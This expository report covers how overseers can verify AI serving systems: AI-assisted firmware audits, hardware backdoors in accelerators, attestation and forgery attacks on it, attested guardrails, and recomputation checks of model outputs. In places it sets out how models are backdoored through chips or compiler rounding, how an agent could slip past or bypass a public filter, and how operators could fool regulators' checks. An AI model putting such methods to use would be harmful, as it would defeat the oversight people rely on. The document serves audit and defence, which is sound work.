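Without source code, an analyst can use a decompiler, which turns machine instructions back into something like the original program. The result usually lacks the programmer's comments and most of the meaningful names, so understanding it used to take an expert weeks or months. Moore's slides give unusually detailed figures for how much AI has sped this up for BMC firmware.

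| Stage of Moore's project | Result |
|---|---|
| Firmware collected | 282 versions from 40 vendors |
| Firmware decompiled | 1,897 modules |
| Leads raised for follow-up | 620 |
| Failed experiments written up | 396 |
| Confirmed findings | 123, including 9 critical and 14 high severity |
| Security advisories drafted | 35, for 8 vendors |

The AI models processed 38 billion tokens in one month. They used only 5 percent of these to unpack and analyse firmware, and half to measure how many devices the flaws affected. The lack of source code therefore added little to the computation Moore needed.

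Moore never got a complete file system from the products of seven of the 40 vendors. HPE's firmware runs on an uncommon operating system, and his standard tools failed on it until he rebuilt the program's layout. An AI model's account of a flaw can sound plausible and still be wrong, so he confirmed some of the findings with live tests on nine physical servers.

Moore also gave eight AI models the same module of HPE firmware and checked their findings line by line. His list had 12 entries, ranging from serious flaws to minor weaknesses. Six were found by all eight models, and two by only one model each. An auditor who used a single model could easily have missed something. Some auditors filter out false alarms by keeping only findings that several models agree on, which here would have discarded two correct findings.

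No comparable survey of GPU firmware appears to be public. Lebar found dozens of bugs in NVIDIA's closed compiler by running it on test programs, without reading its binary. A criminal would ignore the CUDA licence's ban on decompiling, but a regulator's auditor would probably respect it or seek an exemption.

### Attackers can read the code too

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge (not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force study), argued in 2002 that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under idealised conditions. He started from the observation that flaws in large programs become harder to find as people remove the easy ones. After T tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new flaw is roughly K/T, where K is a constant for that program.

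Suppose a person without the source code can run one useful test an hour, and a person with it can run λ tests an hour. Defenders search for t hours before the product's release, and attackers start afterwards.

- If nobody has the source, defenders run t tests, and attackers then find flaws at a rate of K/t an hour.
- If everybody has the source, defenders run λt tests, and each further test has a K/(λt) chance of success. Attackers run λ tests an hour, so their rate is λ × K/(λt) = K/t, the same as before.
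- If only the maker has the source, attackers run one test an hour and their rate is K/(λt), which is λ times lower.

The third case is the usual argument for keeping code closed. AI weakens it, because a model that reads binaries nearly as well as source brings λ close to 1, and all three rates are equal when λ is 1. The calculation also assumes that defenders spend the same number of hours searching in each case. Publishing the code may attract more defenders, which would favour openness, although EDK II's reviewers and testers missed its flaw for 18 years.

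Closed source code can also leak. Moore's history of BMC research includes a 2021 ransomware attack that leaked the source code for AMI's MegaRAC. After such a leak, criminals can read code that most customers and regulators still can't inspect.

Google's firmware team found the EDK II flaw in May 2026, and Anthropic's model found it independently in early September. If two companies could find an 18-year-old flaw within about four months of each other, an attacker with similar tools could have found it before the public disclosure on 22 October. Attackers can also learn about the flaw from the published fix and exploit it on servers whose makers have not yet released new firmware.

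Anderson's calculation treats the maker as a defender, which suits a company worried about outside attackers. But a regulator may distrust the maker itself. Closed source then gives the maker an advantage over the regulator, so openness can be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the number of flaws. Cheaper binary analysis gives the regulator some of the independence that open source would, without the maker's consent.

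### Formal proof and its assumptions

Proof can rule out whole classes of flaws instead of finding them one at a time. The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C when its developers announced their proof that it was correct in 2009. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of reusable tools. Testing had found 16 defects before the proof work began, and the proof work uncovered another 144.

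At the same rate, a driver with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years to verify. AI could reduce this considerably by writing the proofs, because a computer checks every step and rejects false ones, whoever wrote them. Someone would still have to write the specification and decide whether it described the right behaviour.

The original proof of seL4 assumed that the C compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Researchers later proved that one version's binary matched its C code, which removed the compiler assumption but not the hardware one. In 2018, researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors that let programs read the kernel's memory. The steps in the proof were correct, but these chips did not behave as it assumed, so seL4's developers had to add a protection for them.

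CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output preserves the meaning of the source program. In 2011, Yang, Regehr and colleagues tested many C compilers, including CompCert, with randomly generated programs. All the others sometimes produced wrong code. The researchers found a few errors in the unproved parts of CompCert, but none in the proved parts after six years of processor time. An overseer could use CompCert to build some open firmware, but not to compile a model for a GPU.

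NVIDIA has used a more modest form of proof for some of its security-critical firmware. It wrote that firmware in SPARK, a programming language whose tools can prove that a program never makes certain mistakes, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. These proofs would rule out many of the common errors listed in driver security bulletins. But outsiders cannot rerun them without the source code, so they have to trust NVIDIA's account of the results.

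### Backdoors in accelerator chips

A perfect audit of the software still doesn't check the circuits that run it. Two research teams have shown that an altered accelerator can give wrong answers even when the model's files are intact or appear harmless.

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues altered a commercial Xilinx accelerator design running a traffic-sign classifier. When a stop sign carried a trigger, the system classified it as a right-of-way sign. The chip replaced 30 of the model's parameters during the calculation but left the copy of the model outside the chip unchanged, so a hash of that copy would still have matched the original.

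HAMLOCK, an attack developed at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida, splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that two tools for detecting tampered models failed to detect it. When the researchers planted the same trigger by ordinary means, detection tools caught it almost every time.

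| | Warnecke and colleagues | HAMLOCK |
|---|---|---|
| Extra circuitry | 0.24 percent | About 0.1 percent at most |
| Effect of the trigger on the altered chip | Reliably changed the traffic sign's label | Wrong label every time, in the simplest version |
| Effect of the trigger on an unaltered chip | None, because the model is clean | Wrong label less than 1 percent of the time |
| Effect on ordinary use | No slowdown | Accuracy fell by a few percent at most |

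A laboratory that tested the insurer's model on the laboratory's own unaltered chips would have almost no chance of finding either backdoor. Testing on the insurer's chips would help only if the laboratory happened to use the trigger. The gateway monitor would still receive the text sent to customers, but if the monitor is a neural network, an altered chip could affect the monitor too.

Both attacks require access to the chip's design or manufacture and detailed knowledge of the model. Warnecke and colleagues think this is within reach of states and multinational companies. Their 30 parameters were 0.069 percent of the model, so the whole model had only about 43,000, while large language models have billions. Both teams tested only image classifiers. Swarup Bhunia, who co-wrote HAMLOCK, expects the method to work on language models and is now studying it, but the existing experiments don't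 show that it does.

### Imaging chips

Puschner and colleagues ran the most informative public test of chip imaging, published in 2023 as *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They exposed the circuits of four chips, took thousands of electron-microscope images and used software to compare the images with the design files. One team had secretly made 40 small changes to the design files, and the other had to find them. The first team changed the files because manufacturing altered chips would have been expensive, and changing the files created the same kind of mismatch.

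| Chip generation | Result |
|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | Found every change |
| 65 nanometres | Found every change |
| 40 nanometres | Found every change |
| 28 nanometres | Missed three changes |

The overall detection rate was 37 out of 40, or 92.5 percent. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells (the small blocks of transistors that engineers assemble into a chip), or roughly one per 3,000 cells.

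These results are encouraging for older chips, such as those in many management controllers. They are harder to apply to an accelerator like NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 billion transistors and is made with a process several generations newer than 28 nanometres. At the same false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 alarms to resolve. The only misses also came from the newest of the four chips, but one chip is too little evidence to predict how quickly the detection rate falls as chips get newer.

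Imaging destroys the chip, so an inspector can only check a sample. If a factory had altered one chip in a thousand, a laboratory that imaged ten would find none of the altered ones about 99 percent of the time. Some changes may also be invisible in ordinary images. In 2013 Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer could sabotage a circuit by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without altering the visible layout.

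The method also depends on trustworthy design files. It could expose a factory that added Warnecke and colleagues' circuit to a clean design, but not a designer who had included the circuit from the start. To catch the designer, an inspector would have to work out what the circuits do, which Warnecke and colleagues describe as challenging in its own right.

### What an audit certifies

An audit of firmware applies to one version, and an update can make it obsolete. NVIDIA's September 2026 release fixed 114 flaws in its GPU software, so any audit of the August driver would have been out of date. A reviewer who has already read the old version can often review only the changes, which takes much less work than starting again. But a small change can also expose an old mistake elsewhere, as removing a workaround did in the Claude compiler fault.

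An audit can also go out of date because people find new flaws in code that hasn't changed. Moore calculated the share of devices that an attacker could easily exploit without a password, first counting only the flaws known before his project and then including those he found.

| Devices exploitable without a password | On the internet | Inside company networks |
|---|---|---|
| From flaws already known | 2.0 percent | 8.3 percent |
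| Including Moore's findings | 22.9 percent | 29.2 percent |

An inspector checking the internet devices for known flaws of this kind would have passed 98 percent of them, but more than a fifth of all the devices were exploitable in ways the inspector could not have recognised. A regulator should therefore ask for new reviews of old code, especially when a more capable AI model becomes available. Several rounds of human review missed the EDK II mistake before two companies' models found it in the same year.

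An audit's findings also depend on who did it and what they were looking for. The insurer's audit certificate should name the reviewers and any AI models they used, and state the scope, the date, the configuration they examined and the firmware's hash. Without these details, the regulator cannot tell whether "no critical flaws found" followed two days of automated scanning or nine months of work by specialists.

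The hash is useful only if the regulator can verify what firmware the insurer's servers are running. iLOBleed showed that the version number a BMC reports is poor evidence of this.

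## Attestation: proving which code is running

Attestation offers better evidence than a version number. The chip reports which code it loaded and signs the report with a key that the operator's software can't reach. If this works, a regulator can find out which code started on the insurer's server without relying on the insurer's account.

On AI servers, attestation usually comes with confidential computing. The insurer would put its serving software in a confidential virtual machine. The server's main processor encrypts that machine's memory and keeps the hypervisor and the administrators out of it. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's GPUs have been able to join the protected area since the H100 generation.

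### From a fused key to a released secret

Gu and colleagues worked out most of the following steps by watching an H100 start up. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the process more briefly for the newer Blackwell chips.

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a different private key into each GPU and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Software, firmware and the server never see the private key.
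2. When the GPU starts, it first runs code from read-only memory. This code checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the next piece before running it, and so on. This is secure boot.
3. The GPU also computes a hash of each piece, known as a measurement. It mixes firmware measurements with a secret in the chip to derive a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware gives a different key. The GPU uses its first key to sign a certificate for the second.
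4. A program called the verifier, running in the confidential virtual machine, sends the GPU a fresh random number and asks for a report. The GPU returns 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. It adds the driver and firmware versions and signs everything with the attestation key. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
5. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from the GPU up to NVIDIA's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's list of known-good measurements for those versions and compares them with the report.
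6. The main processor produces a similar report on the virtual machine. If both reports pass, whoever holds the secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model, sends them to the virtual machine.

The read-only code and the fused key form the GPU's root of trust. Every later check depends on them, and nothing else in the chain checks them. Some servers add a separate security chip that also verifies the GPU's first firmware.

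Measurement can also catch an old release with known flaws, which secure boot may allow to start because its signature is valid. The verifier can identify the release from its measurements.

### What the reports leave out

The GPU's report covers firmware and settings, not the insurer's model. To support the weight integrity claim, the virtual machine needs a program that hashes the weights and loads them only if they match the laboratory's. The processor's report contains a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, so it can show this program was present. The laboratory could also encrypt the tested weights and give the key only to a virtual machine that passes attestation. Encryption alone would prove that the machine can read the tested weights, but not that it uses them.

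Another limit is that attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the serving software or the driver, the start-up measurements stay the same. Intel's TDX has four registers that can record changes while the machine is running, but a compromised program may not record its own compromise.

Attestation and isolation together still reduce the number of parts that a regulator must trust. If the isolation holds, the integrity of the weights no longer depends on the GPU server's hypervisor, host firmware or BMC. Intruders who controlled NHN Cloud's hypervisors could have shut down a confidential virtual machine, but they should not have been able to read or change its memory.

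### A known binary may still be unsound

Attestation shows that a particular binary was loaded. To conclude that the binary behaves properly, someone must also examine it, or examine its source code and confirm that the binary was built from that source.

For the GPU's firmware, NVIDIA supplies the code, the fused key, the certificates and the list of known-good measurements. A match proves that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA released, so a regulator who distrusts the insurer can rule out that the insurer substituted its own. It doesn't prove that NVIDIA's firmware is itself trustworthy. An outdated release also matches NVIDIA's list for its version, so a verifier needs a rule about which versions to accept.

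Reproducible builds can connect the attested binary to its source, but few projects provide them. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild software that runs under confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors. They sampled it from a list of open-source projects and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces.

| Stage | Deployments |
|---|---|
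| Studied | 115 |
| Offered both source code and a measurement or binary to compare with | 27 |
| Compiled successfully | 25 |
| Matched, using public instructions alone | 7 |
| Matched after the developers supplied more information | 3 |

About 91 percent therefore failed. Some causes were trivial, such as stored timestamps. In other cases, developers had put secret material in the protected program, so no outsider could reproduce it. Only one of the 12 developers interviewed called reproducibility a priority. When a rebuild fails, outsiders can't confirm that the attested binary was built from the source, though the failure isn't a sign of tampering.

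Wilde and colleagues suggest that a few skilled users could rebuild the software and publish the correct measurement, so that other customers don't have to. A contracted source review can serve the same purpose if the reviewer publishes the firmware's hash. The regulator can then use attestation to check that the insurer's server loaded the reviewed version.

### What outsiders could learn about NVIDIA's design

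Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct NVIDIA's system because the company had published only overviews, a talk and some patents written in broad legal language. The talk and the patents differed on which of the GPU's security processors produces attestation reports. The researchers could not settle this from outside, but considered it unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted area.

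They did establish the main steps of the start-up sequence, the chain of certificates and the list of keys that protect traffic between the processor and the GPU. They also found gaps in that protection. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through shared memory that the server's operator can see.

- The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's management firmware, but leaves the record of which commands are waiting unencrypted. A malicious operator could read that record and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands.
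- Large memory transfers took measurably longer than small ones, so an observer could estimate their size. The researchers timed 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine.
- The signal that tells the driver the GPU has finished erasing memory has no protection, so an operator could tamper with it.

None of these gaps let the researchers read a prompt or change a weight. But a GPU with all of them can pass attestation, because the gaps are in the design NVIDIA approved.

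Closed-source CUDA software controls the route that carries the weights and prompts. The researchers could observe which keys the software requested on that route, but had to infer how it used them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. Their newest test software used driver version 570, and NVIDIA's later tests used version 595, so some details may have changed. Chip makers are also developing a way for the GPU to access protected memory directly, and Linux added the first support for it in February 2026.

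### Models that need several GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU. Whether confidential computing works across several GPUs depends on the chip, and older sources may be out of date. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could use only one of them in a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode that gives one virtual machine several H100s. This mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but, for speed, not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Someone able to tap those links could read or alter the data.

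NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs close this gap. The company states that its B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing with NVLink encryption on up to eight GPUs. In its tests on the B300, confidential computing reduced output by 1 to 7.5 percent, depending on the workload. The test model's 397 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would not fit in one B300's 288 gigabytes of memory, so the test must have used more than one GPU. A model spread over several of these eight-GPU servers also needs protection for the network between them, and its operator needs a way to show that every server passed attestation.

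### Forged reports

A signed report is worthless if someone else obtains the signing key. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that they had obtained Intel's. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes their device, which sits between a server's memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000.

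The attack works because server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Intel's older chips for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The simpler method is a compromise that lets Intel's server chips protect up to a terabyte.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel server that had every security update and that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. The key let them sign a report describing any software they liked. They then ran AI workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They didn't need to break the GPU's key, because they presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. The forged Intel report hid that the two machines were unrelated.

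More attacks followed in 2026, and two of them needed no physical access.

| Attack | Public since | What the attacker needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access, control of the operating system, under $1,000 | Forged Intel reports; keys stolen from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | May 2026 | Software only | Theft of the secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors |
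| DDRop | September 2026 | Physical access for a few minutes, control of the server, a cheap device | Forged Intel reports; interference with protected machines on Intel and AMD |
| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Forged AMD reports; protected memory read and changed |

Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a smaller device that runs at the memory's full speed, which makes it harder to notice. The device makes the processor read old data as if it were new. This works because the encryption keeps data secret but doesn't show whether it is current. The attacker must also control the server, according to *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026).

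Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigation. Intel has also indicated that it can't repair the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also states that a fix requires new hardware, and notes that guarded data centres are better protected in the meantime.

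Guards help protect a server from outsiders and the data centre's customers. If the server is in the insurer's own building, they don't help a regulator who doubts the insurer, because the insurer can open the case whenever it likes. The same applies to any company or government that owns the hardware it makes claims about. If the insurer rents a server from a large cloud provider, the insurer's staff can't touch the machine, but the regulator has to trust the provider's locks and employees.

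The software attacks weaken even that arrangement. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that a malicious hypervisor could forge valid attestation reports on affected AMD systems. A dishonest cloud provider controls the hypervisor, and so did the intruders at NHN Cloud. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), AMD's processors derive their signing keys from the firmware's version numbers and a secret in the chip, so anyone who stole that secret could sign reports that list newer firmware than the server has.

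Ordinary attestation doesn't show where a processor is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check its location, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that include an attestation report. An attacker could show a customer a genuine report from a sound server while diverting the customer's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

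### Apple's public log

Apple has gone further than most companies in pairing attestation with published code. Its Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. In its 2024 announcement, which Willison (2024) quotes, Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version and list it in an append-only public log. A customer's device sends data only to a server that attests that its software is listed in the log. Apple could still write a harmful version, but it would have to list that version in the log before any customer's device would send data to a server running it.

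Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires servers to have no privileged interface that would let staff bypass the protections, even during an outage, and no way to load software that would create one. Researchers can run the published images on their own computers.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, tested how far outsiders can check these promises. Apple had published only part of the source code, its builds were not reproducible, and the binaries lacked the names that help an analyst understand them. The researchers confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but the servers did not always behave as the source suggested. The source contains a check on the signature of a token that shows a device may use the service, but the live servers skipped it, so an auditor who had read only the source would have wrongly concluded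 that the check was in force. A token that should have worked only once also worked between two and five times. These faults did not let strangers use the service or read anyone's data.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that Apple may publish some binaries up to 90 days late in certain circumstances. It also argues that matching binaries would not show what approved software does with data it is allowed to read. The software could, for instance, use customers' requests to train a model, so a reviewer would have to examine the weights and settings as well as the program.

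In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that address weaknesses in ordinary attestation. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, which makes it harder to add an outside server unnoticed. For components that could leak customers' data, the software attestation also depends on at least two roots of trust from different vendors, so a single stolen key should not be enough to forge it. Apple counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base instead of assuming that confidential computing will keep them out. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software for outsiders to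 inspect.

Outsiders could check less of Google's own service, Private AI Compute, when it launched. Google said an external auditor had validated the design of the first release, and that the company planned to add more attestation and transparency later.

The insurer could use Apple's method even though it has promised to keep logs for five years and Apple designed its service to keep no record of requests. It could publish the image of its gateway, including the monitor and the logging software, and have its customer app connect only to gateways that attest to a published image. An administrator who wanted to switch the monitor off would then have to publish an image without it or lose the customers' connections.

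### Caliptra's open root of trust

Apple publishes the software that its servers load, but the chips that measure and sign it remain closed. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced an open design called Caliptra through the Open Compute Project. A company can build this small block of circuitry into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator, to measure the chip's firmware and sign attestation reports. Anyone can read Caliptra's circuit design, read-only start-up code and firmware.

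| | NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | A chip with Caliptra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Closed | Closed | Open design |
| Code that the chip loads | Closed firmware, open kernel-mode driver | Published binaries, some source code | Up to the chip's maker |
| Source of the known-good measurements | NVIDIA | A public log | Up to the chip's maker |

Caliptra's shared open design lets many people examine the part that every later check relies on, and keeps each company from making its own mistakes in designing it. But a flaw that all the reviewers miss would affect every chip that uses the block. Caliptra can measure closed firmware just as well as open firmware, so its report may cover code that no outsider has read. An overseer would still need to image a sample chip to confirm that the maker had built the block without changes, and the maker also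 decides how to connect the block to the rest of the chip.

### Attesting a safety filter

Attestation can directly support a monitoring claim if the code is public and small. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way for a guardrail, a filter that checks an AI agent's inputs and answers. The developer wants to prove to users that the filter ran without revealing the agent.

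An open-source program containing the filter starts in an isolated part of an Amazon server, and the hardware measures it. The program then loads the developer's private agent and passes all the agent's inputs and outputs through the filter. For each question x and answer r, Amazon's system signs a document containing the program's measurement m and the hash d = H(x, r). A user computes both values independently and compares them with the signed ones.

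In tests, users' checks detected all 10 attempts to run a modified filter, all 100 altered documents and all 100 altered answers. Running inside the isolated area made the filters and the agent 25 to 38 percent slower, and each signed document added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for an ordinary server that could run the agent.

The proof does not show that an answer is safe. The content filter in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, caught 54 percent of unsafe texts, and 41 percent of the texts it flagged were harmless. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it. If the agent can run commands inside the isolated area, it might bypass the filter, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of text instructions.

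The experiment also left the filter's neural network outside the proof. The measured program sent each text over the internet to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a commercial service. The signed document shows that the program made the request as its source code specifies, but not which weights produced the verdict. To cover the weights, the developer would have to run the filter on an attested GPU with a loading program that checks the weights, and users would have to trust the GPU's maker as well as Amazon.

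## Checks that do not trust the accelerator

Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in the companies that make the chips. An overseer can sometimes avoid trusting either group by checking the model's answers instead of the machine that produced them. Given the same weights, prompt and random numbers, a model should give essentially the same answer on any computer that works correctly. If the regulator repeats one of the insurer's calculations elsewhere and gets the same answer, flaws in the insurer's driver, firmware or compiler did not affect that answer, even if no one can read their code.

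The main argument against requiring auditable accelerator stacks is that, for some claims, the accelerator doesn't need to be in the trusted computing base. This argument covers integrity but not confidentiality, because an intruder can copy conversations from GPU memory without making any answer wrong.

### Running a sample again

The simplest check is recomputation, which means repeating part of a computation on other hardware. The insurer and the regulator could do this.

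1. The gateway logs each prompt, the answer and the model's settings, and regularly sends the regulator the latest hash of the log.
2. After receiving the hash, the regulator picks s entries at random.
3. A computer that the insurer doesn't control runs the laboratory's copy of the weights on those prompts.
4. The regulator compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences between machines.

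The mathematics is the same as for random tests of a compiled model. If someone altered a fraction f of the answers, the chance of finding at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ˢ

With f at 1 percent and s at 300, that is about 95 percent. The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks are as useful for ten million answers as for ten thousand.

| Share of answers altered | 300 checked | 3,000 checked | 30,000 checked |
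|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, estimated the computing power needed to check 3,200 conversations a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, from a model that used 100 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors, with no GPU. Imitating a GPU's exact rounding in software would increase that at least tenfold. If the operator had misreported 0.1 percent of conversations, the check would have a 96 percent chance of catching the misreporting.

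That last figure holds only if the 3,200 conversations are drawn independently, but in the example they come from 50 batches of 64. If an operator altered every conversation in one batch out of a thousand, the regulator would have only 50 independent draws and about a 5 percent chance of detecting the change. The regulator can avoid this by taking single conversations from many different batches. Cankaya found that a conversation's results often depended on the number of other conversations in its batch, but never on their content.

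### What recomputation assumes

The formula only works if the operator can't predict the sample. An insurer that knew which answers the regulator would check could run the approved model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. The regulator therefore chooses the sample after the insurer has committed to its log.

The log must also match the conversations that took place. If the insurer replaces an embarrassing conversation with an invented question and the approved model's genuine answer to it, recomputation will not detect the substitution. Removing the accelerator from the trusted computing base of the weight integrity claim therefore means adding the gateway to it.

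Finally, a check detects an altered answer only if that answer differs from the correct one by more than the tolerance. If half of the alterations fall within the tolerance, the regulator needs twice as many checks for the same chance of detection.

Random checks miss rare tampering even when all of these assumptions hold. In Eclypsium's demonstration, the altered model gave different answers about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If one question in 5,000 touched on the altered topic, 300 random checks would have about a 6 percent chance of including one. The regulator could sample sensitive topics more heavily, but would have to guess which ones the attacker had chosen. The checks would almost certainly miss a backdoor that an attacker triggers once in ten million conversations. For this reason, Cankaya limits the method to detecting operators who misreport a percentage of their work.

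Checking every answer would remove the sampling problem, but it would require running the model twice for each answer. It would still miss a backdoor that both computers shared. For example, if the regulator's and insurer's machines used the same corrupted compiler, both would give the same wrong answer. The regulator's machine should therefore use different software, for the same reason that diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler.

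### Telling tampering from rounding

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so two honest runs can produce different answers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, dealt with this by giving the checker the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random numbers. In the most common sampling method, the software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a temperature setting T, to each token's score ℓᵢ. It then picks the token with the highest total, zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ. The checker calculates the same totals and measures how far the provider's token falls short:

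gap = z(checker's best token) − z(provider's token)

Suppose the checker's totals are 7.31 for "covered" and 7.29 for "included". If the provider wrote "included", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the provider wrote a word with a total of 3.10, the gap is 4.21, and something other than rounding is probably the cause. The parties must fix the seed in advance, because otherwise a provider could try many seeds and keep the answer it liked best.

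The checker can process a whole finished conversation at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it token by token. Karvonen and colleagues tested this method, Token-DiFR, on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. Over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. The researchers set the threshold using honest runs on different GPUs and with different ways of dividing the work.

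Using 300 tokens, the method could detect when a provider had secretly rounded the model's weights to 4 bits. Its detection score was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, with false alarms held to 1 percent. Rounding only the model's cached data on earlier tokens was harder to detect and usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With the largest model and a mixture of GPUs, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but it could when the checker used the same type of GPU and software as the provider. A regulator running one such test a week at a 1 percent false alarm rate would wrongly suspect an honest insurer about once every two years, so a positive result should lead to further checks before any accusation.

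Most of these results come from averages over many tokens, so they show whether a service is sound overall. One changed word in one answer produces one large gap, which an average can hide. To simulate a fault like the one that degraded Claude, Karvonen and colleagues made the software ignore the model's scores 1 percent of the time. They found such faults more easily when they gave more weight to rare, large gaps.

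In other methods, the provider saves a short fingerprint of the model's internal activations while it runs, and the checker recomputes the fingerprint and compares the two. *TOPLOC* describes a scheme that needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and made no errors in the paper's tests, which covered altered models, prompts and precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models missed minor changes, such as some rounding of the weights. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, where the provider and checker used different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach a score of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

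Fingerprints have a weakness that the seed method avoids. A provider could write any text it liked, run the approved model over it, and submit perfect fingerprints, because fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, not that the model generated it. This saves no money, since running the approved model this way costs as much as using it honestly, but it might still appeal to an insurer that wanted to change what customers read.

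### Exact comparison

A dishonest operator could also exploit a tolerance. Cankaya points out that the operator could hide messages in slightly altered outputs, or run unreported work alongside the reported work. Removing the tolerance would close both loopholes.

*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that makes every machine round identically, so that an equality test between independent runs can settle a dispute. Cankaya cites earlier software that kept results the same for every batch size but reduced throughput by about 20 percent, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the routines it wrote for its V4 models.

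Cankaya found that ordinary serving software often needs no changes, because its rounding is repeatable if the operator records a few facts:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights in use
- how the operator divides the model among GPUs
- the software versions, including any custom routines
- the batch size at each step

The exceptions used routines in which many threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Among the models tested, only some with weights stored as integers used such routines.

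Cankaya then wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. For a 4,000-token text, it matched, bit for bit, all 71 million intermediate values in one of the two main building blocks of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. It also matched the other main block on four types of NVIDIA GPU. The program covers only NVIDIA's chips and doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include most of the largest models.

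Exact comparison makes altered weights much easier to catch, because changing a model's opinion on one topic usually also changes the last digits of its activations on unrelated questions. The operator could log a hash of one late activation for each conversation. If the weights had been altered, almost any entry the regulator picked would then fail to match, so f in the formula rises from one in 5,000 to nearly one. This works against an intruder who changes the weights and leaves the logging alone, but not against a compiler backdoor that adds exactly zero until its trigger appears.

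Reproducing a compiler's rounding exactly can hide one kind of attack. Chen and colleagues trained models to misbehave only with a particular compiler's rounding. A program that reproduced this rounding perfectly would also reproduce the misbehaviour and report a match. A regulator worried about this would also have to run an uncompiled version of the model and look for large differences from the compiled one.

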